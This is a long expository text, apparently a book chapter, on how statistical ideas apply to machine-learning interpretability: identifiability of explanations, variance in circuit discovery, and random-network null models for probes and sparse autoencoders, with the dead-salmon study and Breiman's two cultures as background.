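
Disagreement between attribution methods does not by itself make them meaningless. The mean and the median also disagree, sometimes widely, but both have a meaning because people know which question each one answers. Disagreement is a problem for attribution methods because researchers offer them all as answers to "Which features are important?" and seldom name the narrower question each one answers. SHAP could therefore gain an interpretation without any change to its formula if someone worked out and stated the question it answers.

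Counterfactuals and anchors already pass the test. An applicant who learns that £4,000 less debt would have been enough knows which question that answers and that the figure applies only to her own file. An answer can therefore be clear even if it is uninformative about the model as a whole under Günther and colleagues' definition.

### Benchmarks and experts

Researchers often compare explanation methods on benchmark datasets to decide which is best. Bordt and colleagues accept benchmarks as a way to learn how a method behaves, much as statisticians try out a procedure on simulated data, but they doubt that a benchmark can give a method's output meaning. They compare the attempt to collecting representative probability distributions and scoring the mean against the median to find out which is better at interpreting them. That exercise seems absurd because people already understand what each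 number measures and where it fails. For example, the mean is sensitive to a few huge incomes, and neither number shows how lopsided the distribution is.

The comparison has a limit. A statistician who knows how much errors of different sizes matter can choose between the mean and the median, because the mean minimises the average squared error of a single guess and the median minimises the average absolute error. Researchers could likewise use a benchmark built around one specific use to choose between two attribution methods for that use, but somebody would have to specify the use first.

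Bordt and colleagues see the main rival to their position as the idea that a model's explanations should work like a person's account of her own behaviour and so produce trust, cooperation and general understanding. They think the resemblance is superficial and that no single statistic is likely to formalise anything as broad as trust. They agree with human-centred researchers that the work should begin with questions people ask, but they expect most explanations to help mainly experts. Universities have to teach students to read a p-value, and SHAP is at least as complicated. Anyone who reads a SHAP value needs to know, for instance, whether the method ran the model on data unlike any real customer's. They make an exception for counterfactuals, which people can read without training.

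The p-value is an awkward example for this argument, because scientists often mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. It is actually the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null hypothesis is true. So scientific training doesn't guarantee a correct reading even when one exists, and when a statistic has no interpretation, there is no correct reading to learn. Experiments with users would have to show whether experts do better than laypeople. The claim also leaves the bank with a problem, because its explanation is for the applicant rather than an expert.

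### From a summary to an estimate

Nothing so far involves chance. The attributions (0.5, 0) in the two-entry credit model were exact, so they needed no error bars. Uncertainty arises when nobody can calculate the summary in full. Statisticians then distinguish the estimand, the quantity they want to know, from the estimator, the procedure that computes a value for it from data.

Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, proposes defining explanations as expected values, so that standard theory applies to them. One example is

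I(j) = E[ d( s(Xⱼ), s(X̃ⱼ) ) ]

where s is some summary of the model's output, X̃ⱼ is feature j after someone has scrambled it or added noise, d measures the difference, and E averages over customers. The estimator is the average over the customers in the sample. Under mild conditions it approaches the true value as the sample grows. To see how much it varies, a researcher can use the bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on many new samples drawn with replacement from the original one.

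Suppose that, in a sample of 100 customers, scrambling income shifts the score by 0.08 on average and scrambling debt shifts it by 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. The standard error is 0.2/√100, or 0.02. The 95% intervals run from about 0.04 to 0.12 for income and 0.02 to 0.10 for debt, so a different sample of 100 customers could easily reverse the order. With 10,000 customers, the standard error falls to 0.002, and the bank can safely say that income matters more to the model in this sense.

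Ghidini claims that this approach removes the need for studies with people, because an explanation is wrong only if it is too far from the true value. But Ghidini takes back much of this claim by granting that a good explanation might have to be useful, and that measuring usefulness may need people.

The bank must also decide whether it wants to estimate something about the model or about the world. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (Allen, Gan and Zheng, 2023) reviews methods that scientists use to learn about the process that generated their data. For that purpose the fitted model is itself an estimate, and the discovery will be false unless the model captures the process and the explanation captures the model. One check the paper suggests is to fit several families of models and see whether the interpretations agree. This would help a bank that wants to know why people default,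 but it would not help the refused applicant, because the bank did not use the other models to score her.

### Specifying the questions

Ghidini's formula suits attributions better than it suits circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Maxime Méloux and three colleagues, contains a scheme for explanations of every kind. It treats an explanation as a simpler model that stands in for the network and answers questions about it. These questions, or causal queries, may concern the network as it normally runs, or the network after an intervention ("What would it output if this activation were zero?"). The researcher specifies three things:

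- The query distribution μ, which fixes the questions that count and how often each one comes up.
- The class E of explanations she is prepared to accept, such as circuits with at most fifty components.
- The error measure D, which fixes how bad each wrong answer is.

The expected error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = E[ D( the network's answer to q, e's answer to q ) ], with q drawn from μ

and the best explanation is the member of the class E with the smallest L. The researcher can't usually calculate L. She can ask only so many questions, and for each one she can run the network on only so many inputs. Her method is therefore an estimator, and Méloux and his co-authors want it to come with a range of explanations that the evidence doesn't exclude.

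The familiar methods fit into the scheme as follows.

| Method | Acceptable explanations | Questions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Small classifiers that read activations | What property goes with these activations? | Wrong labels |
| Feature attribution | Contributions that add up | How does the output change around this input? | Gap between the sum and the model's output |
| Circuit | Parts of the network | What is the output when the rest is disabled? | Difference from the full network's output |
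| Causal abstraction | Algorithms with alignment maps | What does an interchange intervention do? | Disagreement between network and algorithm |

The scheme allows a formal definition of identifiability. A statistical model with an unknown parameter θ is identifiable if different values of θ always produce different distributions of data. If two values produce the same distribution, researchers cannot tell them apart, however much data they collect. Similarly, an interpretability task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E minimises L, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore.

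### Two pathways that do the same job

A hypothetical network receives a single 0 or 1, copies it along two pathways, A and B, and outputs 1 if either pathway carries a 1. A researcher would accept any of three explanations of the mechanism: the output is whatever A carries, the output is whatever B carries, or the output is 1 if A or B carries a 1. When the input is 1, all three explanations correctly predict an output of 1.

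| Question | Network | "A" | "B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the output normally? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What if A is forced to 0? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| What if B is forced to 0? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| What if both are forced to 0? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If μ contains only normal runs, all three explanations have an expected error of zero. A circuit with A alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly, as does one with B alone. More data can't distinguish the explanations, because all three are also correct on the only other possible input, 0. Suppose instead that μ gives the four questions equal weight and each wrong answer has a loss of 1. Then "A" and "B" each have an expected error of 1/4 and "A or B" has an expected error of zero, so the task is identifiable.

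The class of acceptable explanations matters just as much. A researcher who insists on the smallest possible circuit would drop "A or B", and the other two would tie again at 1/4. She could break the tie by changing the questions so that half force A to 0, a quarter force B to 0 and the rest leave the network alone. "A" would then have an expected error of 1/2 and "B" of 1/4. "B" would be the unique best explanation, but only because of the questions she chose, since the two pathways play identical roles in the network.

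When either of two pathways, A and B, can produce a network's output alone, measuring their effects doesn't show where the mechanism is located. A looks irrelevant because switching it off changes nothing, yet it also seems to be the whole mechanism because keeping only A preserves the output. Both measurements are correct. In the terms of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a component's effect is identifiable, but the mechanism's location is not. It may help to describe the network at a coarser level, with A and B as a single variable.

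Exhaustive searches suggest that ties like this are common, at least in tiny networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that did the task perfectly, with an average of 535.8 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for each in the network. Both aligned perfectly with it, in 159 places altogether.

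Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. Preferring the sparsest circuit didn't single out one explanation either.

Many of the readings in these counts would probably strike a person as variants of one account, because two circuits that differ by one connection count separately, as does the same algorithm in two places. Two different algorithms that both pass every test are harder to dismiss. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may not have this problem, but they want anyone who believes that to show why it would disappear.

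### Fitting an explanation by maximum likelihood

Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, have a narrower aim, which is to choose the features behind each prediction. Their model, LEX, adds a hidden mask z to an ordinary predictor. The mask has a 1 for each feature that the predictor may see and a 0 for each feature that it may not. A second network, the selector, looks at the whole input and gives every mask a probability. Some procedure fills in the hidden features, the predictor works from the completed input, and the final prediction averages over the masks:

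p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) p(z | x)

The researcher fits both networks by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the observed outcomes most probable. The explanation is the average mask. If the outcomes are real repayments, the mask shows which entries help predict repayment. If they are the outputs of an existing model, it shows which entries are enough to reproduce that model's score.

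Senetaire and colleagues show that several earlier methods, originally justified in other ways, amount to maximising a likelihood of this form. That let them compare the methods part by part, and they identified the way hidden features are filled in as a weak point. In one test, each image showed a handwritten digit beside a piece of clothing, and the correct label depended only on the digit, so selecting any pixel from the clothing was a mistake. When the selector could pick about a tenth of the pixels, filling the gaps with random plausible values led to fewer mistakes than filling them with zeros. Zeros make it easier for the selector, which sees the whole image, to encode the answer in the shape of the mask and for the predictor to learn that code.

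The length of the explanation is one of two choices that the likelihood leaves to the researcher. The selector could otherwise reveal every feature, so the researcher has to penalise long masks or fix the number of features revealed. Senetaire and colleagues say that a good penalty is hard to find.

The other choice is how to fill in what is hidden, which matters as much here as it did for Shapley values. In the two-entry credit model, consider a mask that may reveal only one entry. If the procedure infers the hidden entry from the visible one, either x1 or x2 alone reproduces the model's output perfectly, so every average mask from (1, 0) to (0, 1) has the same likelihood. If the procedure draws the hidden entry independently, x2 alone gives the right output only half the time, and (1, 0) is the unique best answer. Senetaire and colleagues count consistency among the advantages of maximum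 likelihood, meaning that the estimates approach the truth as data accumulate. Consistency requires the mask to be identifiable, which here depends on how the researcher fills in the hidden entry.

### What researchers sample when they know every weight

A sceptic might ask what an error bar on an explanation would measure, since a trained network isn't a population and anyone with the file can see every weight and repeat every calculation exactly.

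*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats explanations as estimates because researchers sample inputs. To measure how much a connection e contributes to a behaviour, researchers run the network on a prompt x and replace the connection's value with the one it has on an altered prompt x′. The resulting effect, S(e, x, x′), is exact for that pair of prompts. But a claim about how the network performs a task concerns the average effect over all suitable pairs, and researchers cannot test every pair.

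In GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, the standard deviation of exact effects across prompts was often about half the mean. The average over 100 prompts would then have a standard error of only 5% of the mean. But most researchers use fast approximations of the effects, and these often had a standard deviation larger than their mean. A circuit also includes only the connections whose effects pass a cut-off, so small changes near the cut-off can alter which connections are included.

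Across three models and three tasks, Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times by bootstrap and searched for the circuit again each time. The average overlap between two circuits was 0.561, measured as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections. They tentatively suggest an overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

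Such instability doesn't prove that a task is non-identifiable, because more prompts or a better estimator may reduce it. In a non-identifiable task, explanations would remain tied even with unlimited data. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) built a better estimator in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. When they redrew the prompts, the circuits it found overlapped with each other at least as much as those found by the standard method.

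They also found a kind of variation that no estimator could remove. They gave GPT-2 short sentences that call for a singular or plural verb, written to several templates, and extracted a circuit for each sentence. The templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections with each other. The answer to "How does GPT-2 choose the verb?" therefore depends on which sentences the question covers. Méloux and colleagues had found a fairly high overlap of 0.799 between circuits after paraphrasing their prompts, but they did not paraphrase the verb task, and they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets.

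Some explanations can be calculated exactly. If a bank's model uses only a few features and the bank has decided how to fill in unknown values, it can calculate an applicant's attributions without sampling. Sampling error matters when the exact calculation would take too long, or when the claim covers untested inputs.

### What settles the choice of questions

The researcher has to choose which questions belong in μ and which explanations belong in E, because statistical theory doesn't determine either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* bases both choices on her purpose and denies that a network has a single correct explanation. Once she has fixed the questions, the class of explanations and the error measure, finding the best explanation becomes an objective problem.

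In the two-pathway network, an engineer's purpose determines which explanation she needs. If she wants to disable the behaviour, she needs "A or B", because if she believed "A", she would cut A and find that nothing had changed. If she wants a smaller network that does the same job, she can keep either pathway, so it doesn't matter that the explanation isn't unique.

A purpose is often too vague to determine which questions to use. A bank that wants to "explain its credit decisions" hasn't said whether it cares about small or large changes to a file, or whether files that no customer has should count. Someone with a stake in the result could choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, just as the right weights made "B" the winner. Méloux et al. recommend that researchers preregister their analyses, which would make this harder. A researcher could also try every set of questions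 that the purpose allows and report whether the best explanation changes.

The limits on E depend partly on who will read the explanation. *The Dead Salmons* cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate a system only if it has a handful of interacting parts, and it recommends choosing the class of explanations accordingly. The bank would have to learn from its loan officers how many parts they can follow.

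## Experiments that compare explanations with chance

Once a researcher has chosen her questions and the kinds of explanation she will accept, her method returns the best explanation it can find, even if the network lacks the mechanism she is looking for. She can check for such false positives by running the same method on a system that certainly lacks the mechanism. A well-known example is the 2009 brain scan of a dead salmon.

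### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. The scanner recorded a signal over time from many small cubes of tissue, called voxels. For each voxel, the researchers tested whether the signal differed between the photographs and the rest periods, using a significance threshold of p < 0.001. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, and several of them formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

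At a threshold of 0.001, about one voxel in a thousand passes by chance when there is no real activity, so 8,064 tests should produce about eight false positives. The salmon scan produced twice that many. But neighbouring voxels have similar signals, partly because the software smooths the image, so a chance fluctuation in one voxel tends to appear in those around it too. A cluster of voxels that pass the threshold is therefore weaker evidence of real activity than it seems.

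Bennett and colleagues then repeated the analysis with two standard corrections for the number of tests, one limiting the chance of any false positive and the other limiting the expected share of false positives among the findings. Neither left any active voxels, even with the limit relaxed from 5% to 25%. All the major software packages offered such corrections, but many researchers skipped them. In the later journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of 260 relevant studies in *NeuroImage* for 2008 had reported results without correction. At a conference poster session, 33 of 42 researchers had done the same.

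The same arithmetic applies to interpretability. One of the sparse autoencoders discussed below has 73,728 features, and a researcher who tested each one for a link with the word "mortgage" at the salmon threshold would expect about 74 chance findings. Bennett and colleagues also warn of a separate error, which is to pick the strongest voxels and then report their strength from the same data. Researchers who present an autoencoder's most convincing features make the same error unless they test those features on new text.

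### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied this kind of comparison to feature attribution in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map shows a feature attribution for an image as a picture in which the important pixels stand out. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and watched how the map changed. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change in both cases. With some popular methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, the map hardly changed when they randomised the later layers. It still looked convincing because it traced the outlines of the object, as an edge detector does without any trained model.

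Such a test is useful for ruling methods out, but passing it proves little, because a method that returned new random noise every time would also pass. Researchers also had to judge from pictures and similarity scores how much change was enough to pass.

In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (2019), Burns, Thomason and Tansey gave a formal rule for testing individual features. They replace a feature with plausible but uninformative values and test whether the model's output on the real input differs significantly from its outputs on the replacements. For the refused applicant, the bank would redraw her income many times and check whether her actual score is unusual among the resulting scores. Each feature needs its own test, so they limit the expected share of false discoveries, as Bennett and colleagues did with voxels. One of their two procedures provably stays within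 the limit but takes too much computation for large problems, and the other is a faster approximation. Neither procedure involves a random network, so an untrained network could also have significant features, because its output depends on its input too.

### A significance test for any explanation

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* combines random networks with a formal test. A researcher first chooses a null model, here a recipe for producing networks that have the same architecture but lack the learned computation she claims to have found. The simplest recipe gives every weight a new random value.

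She then chooses a test statistic T, a number that measures how good an explanation is. For a probe, T could be its accuracy on examples not used to train it. For a circuit, T could be how closely the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour. For an attribution method, it could be the correlation between the attributions and the effects of changing the features.

Next, she applies her method to the trained network and calculates T. She does the same for each of B null models, fitting a new explanation every time, so that the method has the same opportunity to find something in a random network as in the real one. The p-value is

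p = (1 + number of null models with T at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

If the trained network were just another draw from the null models, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. With 100 null models, its chance of ranking in the top five would be 5/101, or about 0.0495. That is the p-value when four null models score at least as well as the trained network. The trained network is counted too, which adds 1 to both the numerator and the denominator.

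The paper says that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain if the null models have entirely random weights. This claim is too strong by the paper's own account, because the formula only limits the rate of false alarms. At a 5% threshold, up to one random network in twenty would still pass the test.

### Three probes

The researchers tried the test on three probing tasks. Two used BERT, an early language model from Google, and the third used the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia. For each task, they split the data into ten parts and tested each part with a probe trained on the other nine.

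| Property | Network | Data | Null models | Layers that beat the null models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is favourable | BERT | 1,000 sentences | 100 networks with random weights | None |
| Part of speech of each word | BERT | 500 sentences | 100 networks with random weights | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160m | Place names | 100 networks with trained embeddings and random weights elsewhere | Final layers |

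On the sentiment task, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat random guessing, the usual comparison. But at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of probes on the random networks. A random network still starts with the same list of numbers each time the word "dreadful" appears, and averaging over the sentence preserves some information about which words it contains. A probe on a random network can therefore learn that certain words go with bad reviews.

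This result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The trained network's advantage grew towards the later layers, and a larger experiment might confirm that advantage. If a probe is right about 80% of the time, its accuracy on 1,000 sentences has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss a small advantage.

Accuracy for parts of speech was highest in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found. Only those layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat the usual baseline of always guessing the most common tag.

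The third task uses place names from Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), who probed language models to test whether they represent space and time. The probe predicts each place's coordinates, and its score is R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that it accounts for. Pythia's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text before the first layer, gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was about 25 standard deviations by the end of the network.

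The difference of 25 standard deviations is relative to the spread among the random networks. These networks all shared the same embeddings and presumably scored much alike, so a modest improvement could be many standard deviations. Most of the geography that the probe could read was already in the embeddings. Training produced those embeddings too, so Pythia did learn something about where places are, but the result gives only limited support to the idea that its layers compute a map.

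### How many random networks to use

The number of null models limits how small the p-value can be. With 20 random networks, the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all of them to pass at the 5% level. If one random network does as well, the p-value doubles to about 0.095. With 100 networks, the minimum is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

That is enough for one test, but the researchers tested all twelve layers of BERT. If the tests were independent, twelve of them at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. Since 1/(B + 1) is that small only when B is at least 239, no layer could have passed with 100 random networks, however well its probe performed.

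The appendix describes no correction for the number of layers, although the salmon study that gave the paper its name warned about uncorrected multiple comparisons. The paper's finding about parts of speech therefore holds for each middle layer individually, but it doesn't meet the strictest standard for the twelve layers together.

Less strict corrections would require fewer random networks. The method that limits the share of false discoveries compares the third-smallest of twelve p-values with 3 × 0.05/12, or 0.0125. If at least three layers of BERT had the minimum p-value of 0.0099, all of those layers would pass. A researcher could also put the layers' scores on a common scale, record the best layer of each random network, and compare the trained network's best layer with those. This is a single test, so 19 random networks would be enough. It also suits layers better than Bonferroni,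 which is too strict when tests are correlated, because adjacent layers resemble each other as adjacent voxels do.

Limited computing power is a poor reason to stop at 20 random networks, because the researcher only has to train the probes on top of them.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Researchers can measure a probe's accuracy because they have labels for the property it is meant to detect. They have no such labels for the features of a sparse autoencoder, so they often score how well the features can be described. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "words about debt". It then reads more passages with certain words marked and uses the description to judge which markings correctly show where the feature is active. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correct marking above an incorrect one, so guessing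 gives 0.5.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. One version was the model before training. For two others, they drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, replacing the embeddings in only one of them. They also made a control that kept the trained weights but gave every word a new random embedding each time it occurred, so the network couldn't tell whether two words were the same.

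They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The randomised versions of the smallest models scored relatively low. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues (2023), who found that such scores separated trained from random single-layer networks. So the score becomes less informative as networks get larger, and people most want explanations of the large ones.

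A cruder measurement, of how widely each feature's activity spread over different words and word fragments, did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few words or fragments at every depth, while activity in the trained networks spread out in later layers, as one would expect if the features there stand for more abstract things. A feature that responds only to the word "loan" is very easy to describe, so it gets a high score even though it reveals almost nothing about what the network learned.

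Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation, not that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained networks. Their experiments cover one family of models and one collection of text, and other data may give different results. They cite Karvonen and colleagues (2024), whose autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Useful concepts in chess, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare, whereas most concepts in language appear in only a small share of sentences.

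That rarity offers a possible explanation for the result. Suppose that the network's input x is a mixture of a few active concepts z out of many, so that x = Dz + noise for some fixed matrix D. A network layer multiplies x by a matrix W, which gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

This is again a mixture of the same few concepts, with WD in place of D. Random weights therefore preserve the sparse structure that an autoencoder is trained to find. Real layers also apply a non-linear step, and in small simulations Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser. They do not establish how much each effect contributes.

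### Randomising the autoencoder instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the trained language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction, the list of numbers that the feature adds to the reconstruction. One version fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder at random values. In a third, the decoder's directions started at random values and could move, but their cosine similarity to those values had to stay at 0.8 or above. (A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.) They tested these versions on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The paper summarises the comparison with these scores.

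| Measure | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading known concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The partly random autoencoders leave 21% of the variation unexplained and the trained ones leave 15%, so the error is 40% larger, and Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines match the trained autoencoders is generous for reconstruction. The third version also leaves considerable room for learning. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can still put 36% of its squared length into something learned. Gemma's activations at the layer they studied have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of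 only about 0.02 in size. This version matched the trained autoencoders' description scores, which suggests that large changes to the learned directions have little effect on the score, but doesn't show that learned directions are unnecessary.

Their experiment on artificial data is more damaging because they knew the right answer. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point from about 20 of them. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs reconstructed about two-thirds of the variation but recovered almost none of the true directions, and one of the three found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them.

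When some directions were much more common than others, as is typical of real activations, all four designs reconstructed 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well while finding few of the right features, even when the data fit its assumptions exactly. Heap and colleagues used TopK for their main experiments, so the similarity they found between trained and random networks doesn't come from choosing one of the weaker designs.

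### Circuits against random circuits

Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively and found dozens of perfect circuits in one tiny trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that such searches also find multiple incompatible explanations in random networks. A perfect circuit in a small network is therefore weak evidence that training produced that mechanism.

Resampling doesn't show whether an explanation is better than chance. The circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in language models with EAP-IG, a gradient-based estimator, changed when they redrew the prompts. A better estimator might make the circuits agree, but it could also return the same circuit every time from a random network, because that network is fixed too. Stability shows that the result doesn't depend on which prompts the researcher drew. To test it against chance, she still needs a null model.

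However, random networks are problematic null models for circuits. An untrained language model gives nearly the same output for every prompt, so a small part of it may closely match the whole. Heap and colleagues had a similar problem with one of their measures, the share of a model's predictive performance that remains when an autoencoder's reconstructions replace the model's activations. The measure was meaningless for the random networks because they had no predictive performance to preserve.

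Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues avoid the problem in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) by working only with the trained network. They use hypothesis tests to check whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, contains all of the mechanism and includes nothing superfluous. The strict tests require the circuit to be ideal, for example by doing the task as well as the full model and having no dispensable connections. More lenient tests check whether the circuit preserves the behaviour better than randomly chosen circuits do, and whether removing it does more harm than removing them.

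They applied the tests to six circuits from the literature. The circuits that researchers had written into a network by hand came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained models met the requirements to varying degrees. The hand-written circuits help check the tests, because a test that rejected a known mechanism would be of little use. Comparison with random circuits is a weak test, though. Most random selections of connections probably break the network, so a circuit can beat them and still be far from a full explanation. Several different circuits could also pass.

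### What survives in a random network

A random network has a great deal of information about its input, unlike the salmon, which had none about the photographs. Its random weights still transform the input in some way, and an autoencoder may describe that transformation faithfully. This is the main reply to the experiments with random networks, and Heap and colleagues raise it themselves.

The reply is correct, and it shows how the probe's result differs from the salmon's. Correcting for the number of tests removed the salmon's active voxels, but it would not stop a probe from reading sentiment in a random BERT. More data would only make the effect clearer, because the random network does carry that information. The mistake is to infer from the probe's success that BERT learned to represent sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about parts of speech. The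 layers that failed its test still contain grammatical information, but the important measure is how much the trained network adds to what a random one passes along.

The conclusions a researcher can draw from a significant result therefore depend on what the null model preserves. The main null models for a probe are as follows.

| Null model | What it preserves | What a better score for the trained network supports |
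|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained activations | The activations carry information about the property |
| Fresh random embedding for every occurrence of a word | The trained weights | The score depends on which words occur |
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the input text | Training made the property easier to read |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | What training put into the embeddings | The layers added something to the embeddings |

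A null model can also preserve too much of the structure being tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends random rotations of a layer's activations as a null model that takes little compute. A rotation mixes the neurons together but keeps all the information that a linear probe can use, so an ordinary linear probe should do equally well before and after. The test would then fail to reject the null hypothesis for every network, trained or not. Rotations make sense for testing claims about individual neurons, such as the claim that one neuron responds only to negative reviews, because mixing the neurons would remove that pattern.

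Suppose an auditor trains a probe that predicts applicants' sex from the activations of a bank's credit-scoring network with 90% accuracy, and probes on networks with random weights do just as well. She then has no evidence that training taught the bank's network to pick out sex. But the random networks don't matter if she wants to know whether the bank can safely share the activations with another department, because anyone who receives the activations can recover applicants' sex from them. She can't learn from either result whether sex affects the credit scores. To find out, she would have to change the information about sex in the activations and see whether the scores change.

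The most informative null model for a claim about how a network performs a task would be a network that performs the task equally well in a different way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests controls that preserve the task, among others, but all three of its experiments use random weights. Researchers can build a task-preserving control for a toy problem by hand-coding a different algorithm into each of two networks. Building one for a large language model seems much harder, because they would first have to know which algorithm the original model uses.

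## Why many machine learning researchers set statistical methods aside

Many machine learning researchers leave out checks such as comparing a probe with probes on random networks, even though this comparison takes little computing power and uses decades-old statistics. Some have considered classical statistics and rejected it for stated reasons. Others never learned it well or have little to gain from using it. The stated reasons may or may not apply to explanations of models, and skipping the checks out of habit is not evidence for or against their usefulness.

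### Breiman's two cultures

The statistician Breiman gave the best-known statement of the reasons in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), which describes two ways to learn from data. Both treat nature as a "black box" that turns inputs x into outputs y. A statistician in the data-modelling culture assumes a formula for the box, such as a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. She estimates the weights, tests whether they differ from zero and interprets them as facts about nature. A researcher in the algorithmic culture treats the box as unknown, looks for any function that predicts y well, and judges it by its accuracy on data she didn't use to fit it.

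Breiman objected that the first culture draws conclusions about its formula, and that these are wrong about nature if the formula imitates it poorly. He described a study of sex discrimination in a university's salaries, in which the analyst fitted a weighted sum to data on every faculty member. The sum had 25 variables for academic performance and one for gender, and the weight for gender was significant at the 5% level. People accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination, but few asked whether a weighted sum suited the data, or what a significance test means when the sample is the whole population. When Breiman simulated data with seven inputs, the standard tests of fit accepted a straight-line relationship until the true one was extremely curved.

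This is a good objection to significance tests that assume a formula for how the data arose, but it doesn't affect the comparison with random networks, which needs no such formula.

Breiman also thought that predictive accuracy could show which explanation to believe. He wrote that the goal was "not interpretability, but accurate information". His main example was a dataset of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 measurements each. Logistic regression, a standard data model, misclassified 17.4% of patients and gave the largest standardised weights to variables 7 and 11. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, misclassified 12.3%. When Breiman scrambled one variable at a time, as in a faithfulness test, the forest's errors increased most for variables 12 and 17. The forest did about equally well with either one alone, and no better with both.

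The difference in accuracy is about eight patients. Breiman averaged over 100 random splits of the data, so the result doesn't depend on the luck of any one split, but every split reuses the same 155 people, and he gave no error bar for the difference. Variables 12 and 17 are also highly correlated, so calling either one "important" is ambiguous, as it was for the bank's two income entries. Bradley Efron, who had analysed the same patients years earlier, raised this problem in a comment printed with the article. One or other of the two variables had appeared in 60% of his bootstrap samples, hardly more than the 59% for variable 19. He asked in what sense any of them was important, and the forest's higher accuracy doesn't resolve that question.

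### The debate at NIPS 2017

On 7 December 2017, speakers at a symposium on interpretability in Long Beach debated whether machine learning needed explanations at all. The symposium was part of NIPS (now NeurIPS), the field's main conference, and its proceedings appeared as Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues (2017), *Interpretable Machine Learning*. The programme entry, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), names three of the speakers. LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, argued that machine learning doesn't need interpretability. By one account, his main point was that testing is what ultimately matters, and he mentioned that people took aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked.

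Caruana brought up the pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk. He thought people can find faults in testing only if they can interpret the results. The example is strong because held-out patients from the same hospitals would have received the same intensive care, so the error would have improved the model's test score. LeCun conceded only that careful testing is necessary.

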